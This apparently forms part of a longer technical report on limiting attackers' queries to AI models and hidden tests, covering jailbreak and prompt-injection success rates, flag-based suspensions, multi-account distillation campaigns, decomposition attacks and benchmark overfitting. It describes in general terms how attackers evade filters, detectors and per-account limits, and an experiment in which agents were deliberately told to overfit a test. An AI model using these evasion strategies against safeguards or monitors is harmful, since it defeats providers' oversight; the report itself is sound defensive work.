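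The method assumes that the attacker's attempts are independent, and the fitted α holds only for one combination of attack, model, grader and set of goals. A beta distribution also implies that the attacker will achieve every goal eventually. A hundred attempts can't distinguish an impossible goal from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, so predictions far beyond the tested range are guesses about the goals the attacker never achieved in testing.

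### How many queries attacks have taken

Research on image classifiers shows how quickly the number of queries an attack needs can fall. The attacker looks for a small change to a photo that makes the classifier mislabel it. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) compared several attacks on ImageNet photos. An attack from 2017 averaged about 123,000 queries per photo, one from 2018 averaged about 28,000, and the paper's own attack averaged about 1,700. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) reported an average of about 70 against a standard network.

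These figures are not strictly comparable. The 2017 attack used only the classifier's chosen label, while the later ones also used its probabilities, and the 2020 study measured the size of the change differently. Even so, a limit of 1,000 queries that looked strict in 2018 would have stopped few attackers by 2020, and withholding the probabilities would have helped more than the limit.

Attacks on language models often need far fewer queries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) gave 11 attacks equal access to the target model, with at most 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests. Averaged over five models, the final success rate ranged from 24 to 99 percent, and the most efficient attack needed 3.9 calls per request. The researchers then built their own attack, which succeeded on 85 percent of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls. Current models are more advanced than any of these, and an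 AI judge decided what counted as success, so some "successful" replies may have been of little use to a real attacker. But for models like the ones tested, a limit of 20 attempts per goal would give very little protection.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring an attack by the computing operations it uses, because a count of queries treats attacks that need little computation the same as those that need a lot. The measure includes operations used by the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations. The researchers ran three attacks on ten models, with up to ten queries per goal. For one model with 7 billion parameters, succeeding on half of the goals took an average of 23 trillion operations per goal with the attack that needed the least computation,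 and 400 trillion with the one that needed the most. Within a single model, the number of operations needed varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

A safeguard can also improve against one attack and get worse against another. An extra round of safety training on a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the success rate after ten queries from 98 to 75 percent for one of the three attacks, but a second attack's success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent.

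Compute is a poor basis for a limit on a hosted model, though. The longest runs by Ehghaghi et al. took ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 goals, or three minutes per goal, which would deter few serious attackers. He et al. add that outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model, whereas anyone can count calls, and that providers ration calls. Compute matters more when someone attacks a copy offline, where no provider counts calls.

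### Figures for current models

Gray Swan publishes one-attempt results for new models, using jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The table gives its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* figures for three models released in November 2026. The last column gives the formula's ceiling for an attacker who makes ten independent attempts.

| Model | Chemical, 1 attempt | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, at most after 10 |
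|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% |

The true figures after ten attempts could be much lower, and one-attempt results can't show by how much. A provider that wants to use such results to set a limit also needs the figures for higher numbers of attempts.

Attackers vary, as goals do. Gray Swan also reports on 4,508 human red teamers, who attack models to test them. They made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8 percent succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.8 percent chance of success, a person making the average of about 1,260 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once. Yet only 1,179 of the red teamers, or 26 percent, ever did. Some of the others may have tried just a few times, but skill must explain part of the difference, so a limit based on the average attacker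 will be too loose for the best ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports that attackers on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with 15. Among other developers' models, the strongest reached 9.2 percent at 15 attempts, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. The Fable 5.1 figures fit a constant chance of success per attempt almost exactly, but they rest on five successes in about 7,100 trials, too few to show where the success rate would depart from that pattern. They also stop at 15 attempts, whereas the results for Opus 4.5 went up to 100, so they leave out the higher numbers of attempts that a persistent attacker would make.

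Other tests in the same card used attackers that adapted to the model's responses. The table shows results for Fable 5.1 with and without probes, which look for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | If p were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 (78%) | over 99% |
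| Coding, older attacker, probes on | 200 | 2.1% | 18 of 40 (45%) | 98% |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 (95%) | over 99% |
| Coding, newer attacker, probes on | 200 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 (90%) | over 99% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14%) | 13% |

Against the newer attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt from 57 to 13 percent. After 200 attempts, however, the attacker had broken 36 scenarios with the probes in place, compared with 38 without them. Much of the benefit of a better safeguard disappears if the attacker can keep trying, so a limit on attempts and a better detector each help more when the provider uses both.

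All four coding tests used the same model, and replacing the attacker doubled the number of scenarios broken with probes on. Gray Swan had trained the newer attacker for longer, on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers this a highly permissive threat model but intends to use it as its main coding test. A provider that sets an attempt limit from measured success rates should expect those rates to go out of date as attackers improve.

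Limits on a user's account do little against prompt injection, because the attacker isn't the user. One email with hidden instructions can reach a thousand inboxes, and the attacker gets one attempt each time a recipient's AI agent reads it. At a success rate of 0.07 percent, a thousand attempts would succeed 0.7 times on average, and no account would have made more than one suspicious query. An effective limit would have to apply to the sender or to the repeated text.

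### Counting flagged queries

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for systems that filter out bad content. A query that the filter flags as bad hurts the attacker more than one it lets through, because it can get the account throttled or suspended. Image-classifier attacks that looked efficient by total queries made a great many bad ones. The paper's redesigned attacks make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer bad queries, though often with a large increase in the total.

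The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, using only a few eggs. An attacker faces a similar problem when looking for the point on a scale where a filter starts to flag queries. By repeatedly halving the range, the attacker can locate that point among 131,072 positions in 17 queries, but the filter will flag about half of them. An attacker limited to three flags can do slightly better, distinguishing 166,751 positions, by making up to 100 queries. With three flags and only 20 queries, the attacker can distinguish 1,351. As with limits on how often a submission may pass a hidden test, the provider needs a strict limit on flags and a looser one on total queries.

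For attacks on a language model, the protection depends on how often failed attempts draw a flag. Let q be that probability, and suppose the provider suspends an account at its j-th flag. Attempts that fail without a flag change nothing, so the next event that matters is either a success or a flag. It is a success with probability

r = p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

and the chance of a success before suspension is 1 − (1 − r)^j. If p is 1 percent and the limit is three flags, an attacker has a 6 percent chance when the filter flags half of all failed attempts, and 42 percent when it flags one in 20. The second attacker gets about 60 attempts before suspension, and the first only about six.

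Honest users get flagged too. Someone who makes 1,000 harmless queries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false flag, has an 8 percent chance of reaching a three-flag limit. Raising the limit to five flags cuts that to 0.4 percent, but it also raises the chance of success for the attacker who is flagged on half of attempts from 6 to nearly 10 percent. Resetting the count every month also protects heavy users, but it gives attackers a new allowance each time.

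A provider can respond to a flag with something milder than suspension. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, those with both harmless and harmful uses, from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This lowers p for the attacker's remaining attempts, while honest users flagged by mistake keep their accounts. A provider can therefore act on weaker evidence than a ban would require.

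A limit on flagged queries doesn't restrict attacks that the filter fails to flag. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers of Fable 5.1, reported 11 possible breaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic, ten of them consisted of requests that its policy allows individually, and the overall aim was never visible to the model. In four of those ten sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Such requests would use little or none of a budget for flagged queries.

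### From a limit to an attacker's time

A limit on attempts is easier to judge when converted into the time an attacker would need. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to use such an estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. In the paper's example, a developer has a red team attack the safeguards and uses the results to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer enters that estimate into a model of how much the extra effort would deter misuse, and so how much risk remains. The developer repeats the estimate during deployment and responds if the risk rises.

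To illustrate the conversion, suppose a project needs useful answers to 20 forbidden questions. Each attempt takes five minutes and succeeds 1 percent of the time, so an answer takes 100 attempts on average, or 8.3 hours. The filter flags half of the failures, about 50 per answer. If the provider suspends accounts after three flags, each answer uses up about 16.5 accounts. Replacing them at two hours each adds 33 hours. The table gives the total for all 20 answers and two variations.

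| Assumptions | Hours for 20 answers |
|---|---|
| No suspensions | 167 |
| Suspension after three flags | 827 |
| Suspension after three flags, but the filter flags only 5% of failures | 233 |
| Suspension after three flags, but the first successful prompt works for every question | 43 |

Most of the 827 hours is spent replacing accounts, so the estimate depends heavily on how hard accounts are to replace, which the next section covers. It depends even more on whether a successful jailbreak can be reused. An attacker who finds one prompt that works for everything has to search only once, and one who finds such a prompt on the internet spends almost no time. The red team should therefore measure the time to the first success separately from the time to each later one, and the developer has to revise the estimate as soon as a working prompt becomes public.

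A rate limit delays an attacker more than it adds to their work. At ten attempts a day, one account would need 200 days to make the 2,000 attempts in this example. The attacker would still work only 167 hours, and could shorten the wait by using several accounts in parallel. The delay is useful if the provider reviews suspicious accounts within days, but does little without any review.

Time estimates also need to be specific to the kind of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. An average over all categories would greatly overstate the model's resistance to the easier attacks and understate its resistance to biological misuse.

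### The tester's budget

The provider should make the attacker's budget as small as it can, but a red team needs a large one. If m attempts at a goal all fail, the true chance of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as about 3/m, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding therefore takes about 58·k failures in a row. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is more than 5,800 failures at the same goal.

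Few published tests are that large. The testing company 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. If all the prompts had pursued a single goal with equal chances of success, that result would support a limit of about 115 attempts. Prompts spread over many goals support a much lower limit for each. Trajectory Labs made over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, less than a tenth of the 827 hours in the example above, so a safety case that relied on an attacker needing 800 hours would have to extrapolate far beyond that test.

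A small testing budget makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. In one comparison by He and colleagues, an attack on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 43.5 percent of requests within five calls and on 96 percent within 100. Its success rate was lower than a rival attack's at five calls but higher at 100. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the number of queries needed to break half of the goals as infinite if an attack doesn't do so within ten. One model was given this value for two attacks, even though they had succeeded on 31 and 42 percent of goals by the tenth query. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that the model was secure against both.

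The right limit also depends on what counts as an attempt. Cisco measured attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 2.19 percent with single messages and 11.16 percent with conversations of several messages. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74 and 24.68 percent. A provider that counts conversations can't base its limit on a test that used single messages.

Testers can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is, because they usually keep their access however many flags they draw. Anthropic makes this point about its 200-attempt tests, noting that real attackers don't know the exact deployment they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The provider can deal with both problems by letting the red team continue well past the planned limit and logging every attempt in order, with its outcome and whether the filter flagged it. From that log, the provider can calculate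 how many goals the red team would have achieved under any cap on attempts or flags. A red team that can't lose access will probably draw more flags than a careful attacker would, so some of the testers should use accounts that the provider actually suspends.

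## Enforcing a limit across accounts and copies

A limit of ten queries per account lets someone with 100 accounts make 1,000 queries. The budgets in earlier sections depend on everything one adversary learns, so for m accounts with k queries each, the number to use is mk. On a two-answer test, the majority vote then has an apparent accuracy of about

Φ( 0.8 · sqrt(mk/n) )

The accounts don't need to coordinate until the last submission. The table shows how pooling affects this attack on 1,000 items and two limits on jailbreak attempts from the previous section. In the third column, each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. In the fourth, the chance is 1 percent and the filter flags half of all failures. Both columns assume independent attempts.

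| Accounts | Majority vote, 10 queries per account | Chance of a jailbreak, 51 attempts per account | Chance of a jailbreak, three flags per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 30 | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| 100 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

The Ladder, which publishes a new score only for a clear improvement, has the same weakness if it tracks the best score separately for each account. A new account has no earlier score to beat, so its first submission always gets a score. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the majority vote on an ordinary leaderboard with 1,000 items, and the score rose from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions. Zheng points out that the same curve describes an attack on the Ladder by someone who opens a new account for each submission.

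With M accounts and k submissions in total, Zheng's bound on the Ladder's error is of order

(M · log(k) / n)^(1/3)

In the error bound, only the number of submissions is inside the logarithm, so the number of accounts has a larger effect. For 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and 95 percent confidence, the counts in Zheng's proof give an upper bound on the error of about 12 points with one account, 25 with ten and more than 50 with a hundred. Zheng knew of no attack that reaches this bound with a few accounts.

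A second account can also provide a comparison that a single account can't. Suppose a leaderboard hides all scores and shows only exact ranks. A contestant submits an answer sheet from one account, then changes one answer and submits the new version from another account. The ranks show which version is better. The contestant then changes another answer on the better sheet and submits it from the lower-ranked account, which moves ahead only if the change was right. Repeating this recovers the whole answer key in about one submission per item. Zheng therefore advises organizers to show teams with similar scores as tied.

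An organizer can make extra accounts nearly useless by keeping a single best score for the entire leaderboard. A submission then gets a new score only if it clearly beats the best from any account, which brings M back to 1. The drawback is that an honest newcomer with a mediocre model learns only that the model isn't in first place.

### Limits exceeded through many accounts

Baidu's team used 30 accounts to get around ImageNet's cap. Zheng writes that competition hosts disqualify people who secretly sign up for extra accounts, but doesn't say how often. Reports from AI companies in 2026 describe much larger numbers of accounts.

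The reports below concern distillation, which means training one model on the replies of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. According to Just Security, which gives no count, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

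In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The table uses that report's figures. Its last column is a simple average, which assumes each company spread its queries evenly over its accounts.

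| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Zhipu, one operation | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |

A cap of 100 queries a day would have restricted Alibaba and Zhipu but not Xiaomi or Moonshot, whose accounts were on average less active than those of many ordinary users. Banning accounts also had a limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

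The companies wanted replies in bulk, so most of their requests were not part of an adaptive search. But one company sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the company used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. With a limit of ten attempts per account, the search would have required about 1,200 accounts, far fewer than Alibaba or Moonshot had.

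### Searching on a copy of the grader

A query budget limits only queries to the real grader or model. Someone with a copy or a close imitation can develop attacks on it for as long as they like and use real queries only to confirm that the attacks work.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 defeats a safeguard, so five queries give an attacker a 0.5 percent chance of success. Now suppose the attacker first tests attempts on an imitation of the safeguard, and one in five of those that defeat the imitation also defeats the real one. If those successes are independent, five queries give a 67 percent chance. Even a limit of one query leaves a 20 percent chance, so no cap can bring the risk down to 5 percent. Offline work can also replace queries in less direct ways. For example, He and colleagues found that the jailbreak method that needed the fewest calls to its target instead made many calls to the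 attacker's own model.

An owner can undermine a query budget without noticing. If the grader is a public classifier, or a model with open weights (ones that anyone can download) following a published judge prompt, developers can run it on their own hardware without using up the budget. If the deployed model has open weights, there is no cap on attempts against a downloaded copy, and attacks that work on the copy may also work on a related model behind an API.

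A developer can also collect verdicts from a practice service and train its own grader to imitate them, after which it needs no more queries. DeepSeek's requests included similar grading tasks, which Anthropic described as making Claude work as a reward model, a grader used in training.

A copy of the grader lets a developer search for grader errors without limit, but it doesn't reveal the hidden test items, so overfitting to them still takes official queries. The owner of a safety test can therefore publish the items' general design and even a practice grader, as long as a different, private grader decides the official result. The more closely the two graders agree, the more the practice grader helps both honest and dishonest developers. The owner could measure the remaining protection by giving a tester all the public material and unlimited offline work, then counting how many official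 queries the tester needs to attack the test successfully.

Keeping the grader secret prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. An owner could let a few auditors inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, which seems better than publishing it or asking everyone to trust it.

### Linking accounts to one adversary

The value of a per-account limit depends on how hard accounts are to replace. In the previous section's example, an attacker who wanted 20 forbidden answers used up about 330 accounts, each of which took two hours to obtain, and spent 827 hours in total. If a reseller can supply an account in five minutes, the total falls to 194 hours. If each account requires a real person's identity documents, which take 20 hours to arrange, the total rises to nearly 6,800 hours.

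Verifying identity is therefore the most direct remedy, but it can miss stolen accounts. The resellers that Anthropic describes use false identities and stolen cards. They also use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, which would pass an identity check because the customer is real. Anthropic asks for verification when it sees signs of abuse, and bans accounts that don't provide it. Most users therefore don't have to give up privacy, but an attacker whose accounts each look ordinary may never be asked for verification.

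For a hidden test, a limit per organization is usually better. There may be only 50 participants, and the owner can make each sign an agreement that covers its employees and subsidiaries. A large company or university then has to divide one budget among teams that may be unrelated. A developer could also use shell companies to get around the limit. Anthropic reports that MiniMax ran a reselling service through a company with no obvious link to it. If an owner thinks one developer could pass as five, the safe course is to divide the budget by five. A test of 10,000 items that supports 28 queries at a tolerance of 10 points would then allow each participant only five queries.

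Pooled accounting counts related queries against one budget even if they come from different accounts. A shared payment method, coordinated timing or similar content can be evidence that queries are related. Anthropic used payment methods and timing to connect DeepSeek's accounts, and now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one.

Pooling will also link some people who have nothing to do with each other, such as students on the same university network. If a provider has 100,000 honest accounts and wrongly links one in 1,000 of them to a suspicious group, that is 100 accounts, perhaps more than the attacker has. Until there is better evidence, the response to a link should therefore be mild, such as a smaller shared budget or a request for identification.

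Other detectors compare the queries themselves. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, which stores past queries and, if a new one is too similar to any of them, rejects it or bans the account. One such defense made an attacker create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. That was a real obstacle for a lone attacker, but it would be a minor one for a reseller with 20,000 accounts.

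Innocent queries are also often similar. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that honest queries that happen to be alike can cause false positives, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. Adaptive attackers have defeated published detectors of query sequences. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed one and bypassed it in the same paper, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, and *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) discusses a later one that was defeated.

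Newer work on language models tries to detect harmful projects carried out through a series of harmless-looking requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that defenses that track all of a user's queries show promise against such misuse. An attacker can split those queries among accounts, so *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a way to monitor requests across accounts.

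Monitoring is limited if the provider can't tell which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that, when attackers can retry, a defense needs some independent signal or constraint to give robust protection while refusing few honest requests. The options it lists include reliable linking of identities, permission restricted to a particular purpose, and delayed verification, but not a better similarity threshold.

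### Delays, fees and suspensions

A delay works equally well against one account or a thousand. If a leaderboard releases scores once a week, nobody can complete more than 26 rounds of adaptation in six months. This slows attacks that build on each result, but not the majority-vote attack. The delay also gives the leaderboard's owner time to link accounts before their users see any scores. Chatbot users expect answers in seconds, so a chatbot provider has to act after it has already sent answers. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack. At Alibaba's peak rate, an attacker could complete about 250,000 exchanges in two hours.

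Providers can also limit what new accounts can do. 许 reports that API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, which blocks a common way of extracting the models' reasoning. This makes a new account less valuable, whoever owns it, but some developers have to rewrite their software.

Fees deter bulk collection much more than they deter the search for a working attack. At one cent per query, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $1.5 million, but an attacker who needs 2,000 attempts would pay $20. Since September 24, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. A customer who sends 100,000 legitimate requests could still pay for up to 100 that got no answer. Raising fees would exclude many students and small research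 groups before it deterred a determined attacker.

Suspension after flagged queries has to apply to everyone behind the account, or the attacker can collect three more flags on another account. But suspending a reseller or a business cuts off all its customers. If the provider can identify the individual customer, the business should suspend that person and keep its own access.

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that these measures together cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. Part of that reduction came from making replies less useful for training rather than from limiting queries. Even a 99 percent cut in Alibaba's exchanges would leave 1.5 million, too few for some kinds of distillation but ample for someone looking for a single failure.

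Attackers can also switch models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu abandoned Claude Fable after its safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. 许 adds that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. A provider that enforces its limits strictly therefore loses paying customers to less strict providers.

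### The burden on outside safety researchers

People who test safeguards from outside look much like attackers. They send thousands of similar prompts about dangerous subjects, retry the ones that fail, and may use several accounts to check whether results depend on the user. A three-flag limit would almost immediately end a test that needs thousands of failed attempts in a row.

Tighter identity checks burden the same people. In February, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because fraudsters exploited these routes most. This was sensible, but many independent researchers get their access through the same routes. Those without a university or company affiliation may have the most trouble proving who they are.

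A provider can reduce the conflict by giving approved researchers a separate query budget and not counting their flagged queries toward suspension. These researchers would verify their identity, state their purpose and have all their queries logged. The provider could then keep ordinary limits strict. But it would also be choosing who may test its claims, so it should publish its approval criteria, answer applications within a fixed time and allow appeals to someone outside the company.

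## Refreshing the holdout and deciding when a test is worn out

A query budget calculated before a test opens is useful only if the test's owner knows how many queries people make. The owner also has to check whether scores still reflect performance on fresh items. This requires a complete query log, a reserve set of items that never produces feedback, fixed dates for comparing scores on the test and reserve sets, and a rule for replacing items.

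### Logging every query

Each log entry should give the date, the person and organization, the exact model version, the item and grader versions, the feedback given, and who saw it. The log should also cover the test owner's staff. An engineer who runs the test to debug the grader has made a query, and if the engineer tells a developer the result, the developer has received feedback that its query count doesn't include.

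The log should start before the test opens, because owners often use models to choose the items. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests prompt injection against AI agents that use office software such as Gmail and Salesforce. Dingeto and Leeney chose its 215 scenarios from 1,731 candidates, considering only those where the attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. They acknowledge that this makes attack success rates higher than on a random sample, and rely on comparisons between models instead. But the filter also makes Haiku look worse in those comparisons, because it removed scenarios that Haiku had resisted without doing the same for other models.

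The agent program that runs a model can also affect its score. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) ran four models on 68 office tasks through three agent programs. The number of tasks a model solved in all three trials varied by up to 13 between programs. If the log doesn't record which program each developer used, a change of program could be mistaken for progress or overfitting.

The log should also include repeated runs of an unchanged model. Across 37 sets of results on the same tasks, agents passed an average of 47 percent of tasks on a single try and 66 percent at least once in three tries. A developer that could keep the best of three results for each task would gain 19 percentage points without improving the agent. Xiao's rules allow reruns only after technical failures and require any rerun meant to raise a low score to be labeled as such.

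### Comparing the working set with a reserve

The owner should write all the items together and assign them at random to a working set, which produces the feedback, and a reserve. On fixed dates, the owner scores the leading models on both. If a model has accuracy p on items of this kind, and the sets have n₁ and n₂ items, the gap between its two scores has a standard deviation of

s = sqrt( p · (1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

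from chance alone. With 1,000 items in each set and 80 percent accuracy, s is 1.79 points. A gap has to exceed 1.96 · s, or about 3.5 points, to stand out at the 95 percent level.

| Working items | Reserve items | Gap that stands out, 80% accuracy | Gap that stands out, 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

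A smaller gap doesn't rule out overfitting. In the first row, the comparison would detect 3.5 points of true overfitting only about half the time, and overfitting would have to reach 5 points to be detected 80 percent of the time. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If twelve quarterly checks were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46 percent. Raising the threshold to 5.1 points keeps the total chance below 5 percent.

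The reserve may also be slightly harder than the working set by chance, which would affect every check. The owner can correct for most of this by subtracting the gap of a reference model, built before the test opened, from the new model's gap. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10 percent of items, the threshold for a single check falls from 3.5 to about 2.8 points. The correction helps as long as that share is below 16 percent.

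This comparison doesn't reveal a leak that affects both sets. If prompts from both end up in a model's training data, both scores rise and the gap stays near zero. An owner therefore risks leaking the reserve each time they run it through a developer's own service. To catch grader error, experts should reread some of the replies on the same dates. If they reread 200 randomly chosen replies that the grader marked safe and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1.5 percent of such replies are unsafe.

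### Asking a fresh agent to reproduce the result

Bertran and colleagues devised a check that doesn't need a reserve of held-back test items. It assumes that a real improvement in method is usually easier to describe than a gain that comes from chance features of thousands of test items.

Once an AI agent has found a good method, a second agent reads its records and describes the method in at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A third agent gets this description and the training data, but no access to the test or to the first agent's code. It writes its own program to train a model. The owner then scores both agents' models on the test. The reproduction fails if the first model's score is more than 5 percent better, in relative terms.

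To try this out, Bertran and colleagues deliberately made agents overfit. They gave the agents the test items and labels, told them to maximize the score by any means, and on one task cut the test to 200 items. From these runs they saved 102 models, each setting a new best score. For 38 of these, the test score was more than 10 percent better than the score on separate data. Reproduction failed for all 38, and for 6 of the other 64.

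In that experiment, 86 percent of the flagged models had overfitted, but so had 37 percent of all the models. If only 5 percent of all the models had overfitted, about 36 percent of the flags would have been correct, so a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of overfitting. In ordinary use, false flags would probably come from complicated methods. When agents saw only scores, descriptions of 32 tokens were enough to reproduce 38 of 41 results. The three failures were on image tasks where the description left out important details.

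The check would miss small false gains. For a model that scores 80 percent, the 5 percent threshold is 3.8 points, and the experiment counted a model as overfitted only if its score was at least 7.3 points too high. The agents had also trained directly on the test items, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check detects overfitting that builds up gradually from score feedback.

Grader error would usually go undetected, because a trick such as opening every reply with a refusal is easy to describe. A lucky random seed is also easy to describe, because it is just a number. If the test was in the training data of the agents' underlying model, the fresh agent has the same unfair advantage. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

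They also point out that the mathematical guarantee covers the reproduced model, not the original. A cautious developer could release the reproduced model instead, but the guarantee is very weak at this length. With 5,000 test items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it allows an error of about 39 points. The check is most practical for fine-tuning methods found by agents, since few developers could afford to retrain a large model from scratch.

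### Rotating a hidden set, or freezing a public one

AgentRedBench keeps its scenarios private, and its maintainers run every submitted system themselves. They review each submission first, so results take days. A team receives the attack success rate overall, by type of software, and by type of attack. It can also ask for verdicts on individual scenarios, but never sees the attack text. About a fifth of the scenarios form a hidden holdout, for which no team gets individual verdicts. With each major version, the holdout scenarios join the ordinary set and new ones replace them.

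Each team can have three named entries on the leaderboard at a time, but the policy sets no cap on evaluation requests and lets teams withdraw entries. A team could therefore request 30 evaluations and show only the best three. The maintainers keep records of withdrawn entries and could publish how many each team has withdrawn.

Teams may also be able to work out how they did on the hidden fifth. If the overall rates include it, as the policy's wording suggests, a team can subtract the individual verdicts it has received to get its result on the hidden scenarios as a group. The rates by type of software narrow this to very small groups, because several types contain a single product, with perhaps two hidden scenarios. The maintainers could prevent this by calculating the rates they give teams from the ordinary set alone.

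Hiding a fifth of the 215 scenarios gives a holdout of 43, which is too few for a sensitive comparison. With an attack success rate near 50 percent, the gap between the hidden and ordinary scenarios would have to exceed 17 points to be distinguishable from chance. Adding scenarios without removing any also dilutes overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. If scores on the 172 ordinary scenarios are 5 points too good, the combined score after adding the 43 hidden ones is still 4 points too good.

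Dingeto and Leeney promise in one place that new versions will never remove scenarios, but in another that major versions will retire deprecated ones. A test's owner can drop worn items from the current version and still keep every old version on file so that people can check past results.

Xiao selected 68 tasks for ClawProBench's frozen holdout and recorded hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the tasks and the programs that grade them. Anyone can use the hashes to confirm that two systems were given the same test. But the tasks and graders are in a public repository, so a developer can practice on them without limit. Xiao's rules call for labels showing whether a developer tuned its system on the benchmark, but these are reliable only if developers are honest.

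Xiao recommends that future editions rotate some tasks or delay their release, and that the benchmark keep a record of every task it retires. After any change to a grader, the maintainer should publish the old and new hashes and list the affected results. Owners of hidden tests could also publish a single hash of the whole set before an edition opens, so that they can later prove the items didn't change.

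### Double-blind evaluation

To test a proprietary model, a test's owner usually has to send the prompts to the model's developer or persuade the developer to hand over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried double-blind evaluation as an alternative. Its partners were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

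The method uses a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. In the procedure Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals*, the enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, and each side checks this against the software it expects. The developer then sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its prompts, both over encrypted connections. The code runs only after both sides approve it, and they choose who will receive the results.

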